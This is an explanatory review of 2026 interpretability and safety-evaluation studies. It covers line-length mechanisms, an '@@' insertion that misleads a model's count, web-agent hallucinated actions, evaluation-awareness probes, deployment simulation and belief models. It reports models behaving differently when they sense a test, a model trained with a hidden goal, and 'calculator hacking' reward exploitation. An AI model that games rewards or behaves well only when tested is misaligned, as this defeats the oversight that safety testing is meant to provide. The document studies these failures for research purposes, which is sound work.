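*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. Language models learn from a lot of text with lines of limited width, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens, and the numbers don't indicate how many letters each token has.

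In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, which makes 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the sentence were about element 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The model does this in four steps:

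1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Five heads in the first layer already give a good count (R² = 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and 11 heads across both layers raise this to 0.97.
2. At each line break, a partly different set of heads records how long the finished line was.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the current count with the earlier line's length to estimate how many characters remain.
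4. Later layers compare that estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, the probability of a line break goes up.

The comparison in step 3 depends on how the model stores the count. It stores it as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, rather than as a single number that grows along the line. Ten features each cover a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. An attention head multiplies a transformed version of the current token's values by a transformed version of an earlier token's values, and attends more when the result is large. If the count and the width were plain numbers, their product would only rise along the line, without peaking near the limit. With a curve, a boundary head can rotate the counts so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The head then attends most strongly to the previous line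 break when about five characters remain. One such head wouldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Ablating the six dimensions seriously hurt the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the stored count with the average values for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, so the stored count causally affects line breaking.

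### An input designed to mislead the count

The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to `@@` instead. This marker appears in git diffs, which record changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from `@@` rather than from the line break. The heads' behavior suggested that `@@` in ordinary prose would make the model miscount the line's length.

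When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break. The insertion also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. To check whether any stray characters would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect and usually left a line break as the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, and most of those were code symbols such as `>>` and `}}`. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the account implies.

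The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. When they inserted `@@` in one of them, the model's choice depended on how much text came after the symbols, as if the count had restarted there.

This is the kind of prediction that Lee and colleagues ask for. Several of the 180 pairs disrupted line breaks, so a tester inserting random symbols would probably also have found the weakness soon, though they would first have had to think of inserting symbols. All the insertions were in one prompt, so the results don't show how often stray symbols disrupt line breaks in ordinary use.

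The choice of task also helped. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because the mechanism is then more likely to be clean. That advice excludes many of the failures that people most want to explain.

SAE features did poorly as detectors, but a related kind of feature was essential here. The team first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they didn't yet know that the count and the line width were separate quantities, or that the model stored the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the features.

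T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same kind of count in seven openly available models. Probes could read the position in the line from all seven, with an R² ranging from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B. The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku a probe on the values after the second layer reached 0.985. T-Tech did not test the `@@` insertion. The weakness depends on where particular heads attend, so a model could have a similar count without having the same weakness.

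### A web agent that names missing elements

A failure in a realistic setting proved much harder to explain. A web agent is a language model that does tasks on websites by choosing actions such as clicking and typing. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct web agent on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. They counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list.

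Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. Many involved words such as "Search" or "Explore", which suited a reasonable plan for the task but didn't match the page. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

The researchers tried most of the standard tools:

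| Method | Result | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | Predicted hallucinations before the agent wrote anything (AUROC 0.80) | What information the probe reads |
| Steering along a probe's direction | Corrected up to 85% of hallucinations and spoiled 7% of valid actions | Which parts of the network produce the effect |
| Strengthening attention heads and weakening other layers | Corrected at most 8.9% | Which parts cause the failure |
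| Activation patching | Found that the action list influences the choice | Which property of the list matters |
| SAE trained on ordinary text | Found features mostly unrelated to the failure | Which concepts are involved |

Changing one component at a time could make the agent hallucinate, but these hallucinations didn't resemble its usual ones. Amplifying one layer tenfold produced a meaningless string of characters and zeros, whereas the natural errors were well-formed names of things that weren't there. A component that causes errors when altered may therefore not be the source of the natural errors.

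The agent also used different information on different steps. The researchers corrupted the action list on steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. On half of these steps, the agent had used the same element earlier in the task and could recover its name from the record of past actions. On the other half, the list was the only source of the name, and corrupting the list changed the agent's choice. Averaging patching results over both kinds of step therefore gives an inaccurate picture of each.

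Patching works best with closely matched pairs of inputs, but Aghzal and colleagues could not create them because valid and hallucinated actions came from different websites, tasks and histories. Removing the action the agent had chosen led to a hallucination in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

Steering worked best. If its rates held for all the actions, it would cut the share of hallucinations from about 33% to 10%. But when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list with the same content, the probes became much less accurate and steering much less effective. The steering direction apparently reflected something about the format as well as the hallucination, so an ordinary redesign of the agent could disable steering without anyone noticing.

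A much simpler safeguard, which would still work after the redesign, is for the software to check each chosen action against the list of valid actions it already has and ask the agent again if there is no match. This would catch every hallucination as the researchers define it, but only after the agent had written the action. Neither remedy ensures a good choice, because a valid action can still be useless for the task.

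### When the input looks like a test

Developers who test language models before release assume that the models will behave the same way in use. This assumption can fail if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in each. A model that behaves well only when cues in its input suggest a test will pass every test it recognises, just as a policy that ignores the coin completes every ordinary CoinRun level.

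Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction between real use and evaluation in six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, one suggesting a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the models' internal values to get a direction for each layer. They then tested whether these directions separated real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

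In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. This figure overstates the probe's performance unless someone can identify the best layer in advance, because some layers did worse than guessing. Real conversations and MASK questions also differ in subject and style, which may explain part of the score. But a random direction did not separate the two sets in the same way, so the result is still reasonable evidence that all six models represent something related to being tested.

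The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model read 3,000 responses from each model and scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (a strategy adapted to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe didn't predict which prompts would lead to a remark about testing. The correlation between the probe's scores and the awareness scores stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

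Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the direction. Steering towards "test" raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, even though its natural variations do little to predict when the model will mention it.

Neither experiment shows whether the models behave better when they represent the situation as a test. To find out, researchers could run a model on a safety test without steering, with steering against the test direction, and with steering of the same strength in a random direction. If the model misbehaved in 2% of runs without steering, 2% with random steering and 10% with steering against the test direction, some of its good behaviour would seem to depend on representing the situation as a test.

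Even this result could have another explanation, because test questions often involve obvious harm. A direction that separates tests from real use might also carry information about harm, and suppressing it could make the model less cautious for that reason. If the model's behaviour didn't change, it might still be detecting the test in some other way. Repeating the experiment with several directions, and checking that the model still identifies harmful requests, would reduce both doubts.

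Anthropic came close to this design in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Barez and colleagues, the model's behaviour depended on signs that it was being tested, and researchers used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of those signs and evaluate how it behaved without that awareness. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a newer model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The evaluator relied on what the model wrote, but in the six open models such remarks were a poor guide to the internal distinction, so a model that never mentions testing may still be sensitive to it.

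### Forecasting a release from old conversations

Another way to deal with test awareness is to make the tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI without examining any model's internals. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They used the share of replies showing each kind as the forecast of its rate after release.

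They applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 54%. The difficult prompts cover only some of the 20 behaviours. Across all 20, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

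Predicting the actual rates was harder. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are far more common than others, so the correlation can be high even when individual forecasts are several times too high or too low. In a tougher comparison, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

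The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training reward, first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. The users' messages matched real use exactly, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that didn't respond like the real ones. Flaws in the simulated environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

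The models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than they would in traditional tests used naively. Real messages contain few of the cues that let a model recognise a test. They can also reveal unexpected behaviour. An audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though the researchers established this only afterwards. Researchers without access to OpenAI's records can run a weaker version of the simulation on public conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that this still gave useful forecasts.

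### Predicting choices from one inferred belief

Researchers can also predict a model's decisions from its other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for many different responses about the same case. They leave open whether a model holds beliefs and ask only whether the number improves prediction.

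One of their domains is medical. A model reads a patient's details and answers 16 questions related to whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Some ask for a probability, and others ask for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. The researchers use some of the answers to infer the belief *z*, then use *z* to predict the others. For a decision with two options, the probability *P* of choosing the first is

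logit *P* = α + β(logit *z* − logit τ),

where logit *x* means ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The threshold τ is the belief at which a rational decision-maker would switch, given the instructions. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, for example, τ is one third. The constant α allows for a general preference for one option, and β determines how sharply choices change around the threshold.

Suppose *z* is 0.6, α is 0 and β is 3. With a threshold of one third, the formula gives a 96% chance that the model orders the test. If the instructions raised the threshold to 80%, the chance would fall to 5%. The same belief therefore leads to opposite choices, and an observer who knew only that the model had ordered a test in the first case could easily mispredict the second.

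The other two domains were the party game Werewolf, in which players must work out who has a hidden role, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and applied it to the third. They also left one way of describing the decision, such as betting odds, out of the fitting and predicted the choices made under it. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in choices (R²), even when both the domain and the description were new. Weaker models' choices were much less predictable.

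The domain was new only in a limited sense. The researchers fitted the link between belief and choice outside that domain, but they inferred each belief from the model's other answers about the same case. They could not have predicted the model's decision about a patient without first asking it something else about that patient.

### What each method can miss

These methods predict different things, so their accuracies can't be ranked, and comparing their weaknesses is more useful. The web-agent probe predicts single mistakes, deployment simulation predicts rates over many thousands of replies, and the belief model predicts choices, whether right or wrong.

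| Method | Accuracy on its own task | Novelty it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Line-length mechanism | Correctly predicted that `@@` would disrupt line breaks | Anything that misleads parts of the model outside the known mechanism |
| Web-agent probe | AUROC 0.80 | A new format that changes how the model represents the same situation |
| Deployment simulation | Direction of large changes right 84% of the time | New uses, very rare situations and tools that the simulator imitates badly |
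| Belief model | R² about 0.6 to 0.8 for the most capable models | Open-ended actions, and beliefs that change while the model reasons |

Deployment simulation can only include situations that have already occurred. If a company starts selling a model to hospitals, earlier conversations with ordinary users will contain little of what hospital users ask. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so their results provide the least evidence about those uses. A random sample of conversations can also miss rare behaviour, just as a random sample of mazes can miss the rare ones that expose a proxy goal.

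Knowing the mechanism can help with these cases, because researchers don't need to wait for a user to type `@@` in the middle of a paragraph. But they don't yet know the mechanism behind most behaviour of large models. The belief model assumes that the same number governs a model's answers and its decisions, so it would mislead researchers if a model answered questions one way and acted another when the stakes seemed real.

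Researchers could also combine the methods by inserting inputs suggested by an internal mechanism into real conversations, then using the simulator to measure how often the model fails on them. They could also run a probe on the simulated replies to check whether it finds misbehaviour that the grading model misses. Such an experiment would show how much interpretability adds to a good behavioural forecast, which none of these studies measured.

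### Full understanding, useful tasks and assurance

Researchers disagree about how much understanding interpretability should aim for. Barez and colleagues call one programme ambitious interpretability and attribute the case for it to a 2025 essay by Gao. It aims to reverse-engineer a model completely and produce a theory that predicts what the model's algorithms will do. The main argument is that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future systems, because the unexplained parts could hide a failure or deception. Gao accepts that current tools are far from this goal. He proposes starting with lenient measures, such as whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and making them stricter as the methods improve.

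Nanda and colleagues, also in 2025, argued for pragmatic interpretability. They think research can make a large difference without full understanding, and that researchers should choose tasks that they can measure on today's models and that resemble the problems expected from future ones. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Pragmatists will use any method that works, including ones that ignore a model's internals. By that standard, deployment simulation is a success, although it doesn't use interpretability.

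The web agent illustrates what worries the ambitious side. Steering corrected most of the hallucinations, but nobody knew what the direction represented, so nobody could predict which prompt changes would weaken its effect. The line-length study illustrates the pragmatists' concern about effort. Explaining one narrow skill took a detailed investigation, which still left open how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to quantify than a character count.

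Designing models to be easier to explain, as SYMPOL does with decision trees, might satisfy both sides, but Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can lead to a complete understanding of a language model.

They also doubt that interpretability can currently provide assurance. They think existing methods may not be adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. They recommend treating interpretability as one source of evidence among several. Aghzal and colleagues have a more specific doubt. They argue that the standard methods assume a mechanism with few parts and comparable inputs, conditions that agents rarely meet, and they call for methods designed for agents.

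Ambitious and pragmatic researchers can both accept these doubts about present tools. The ambitious can take them as a reason to seek a fuller account, while pragmatists can still find a tool useful if it catches some failures, even if it guarantees nothing. They disagree about what to do when a developer wants to rule out a failure rather than just make it less likely. Gao thinks this requires an account with no important gaps, while Nanda and colleagues would put the effort into whatever measurably reduces the risk now.
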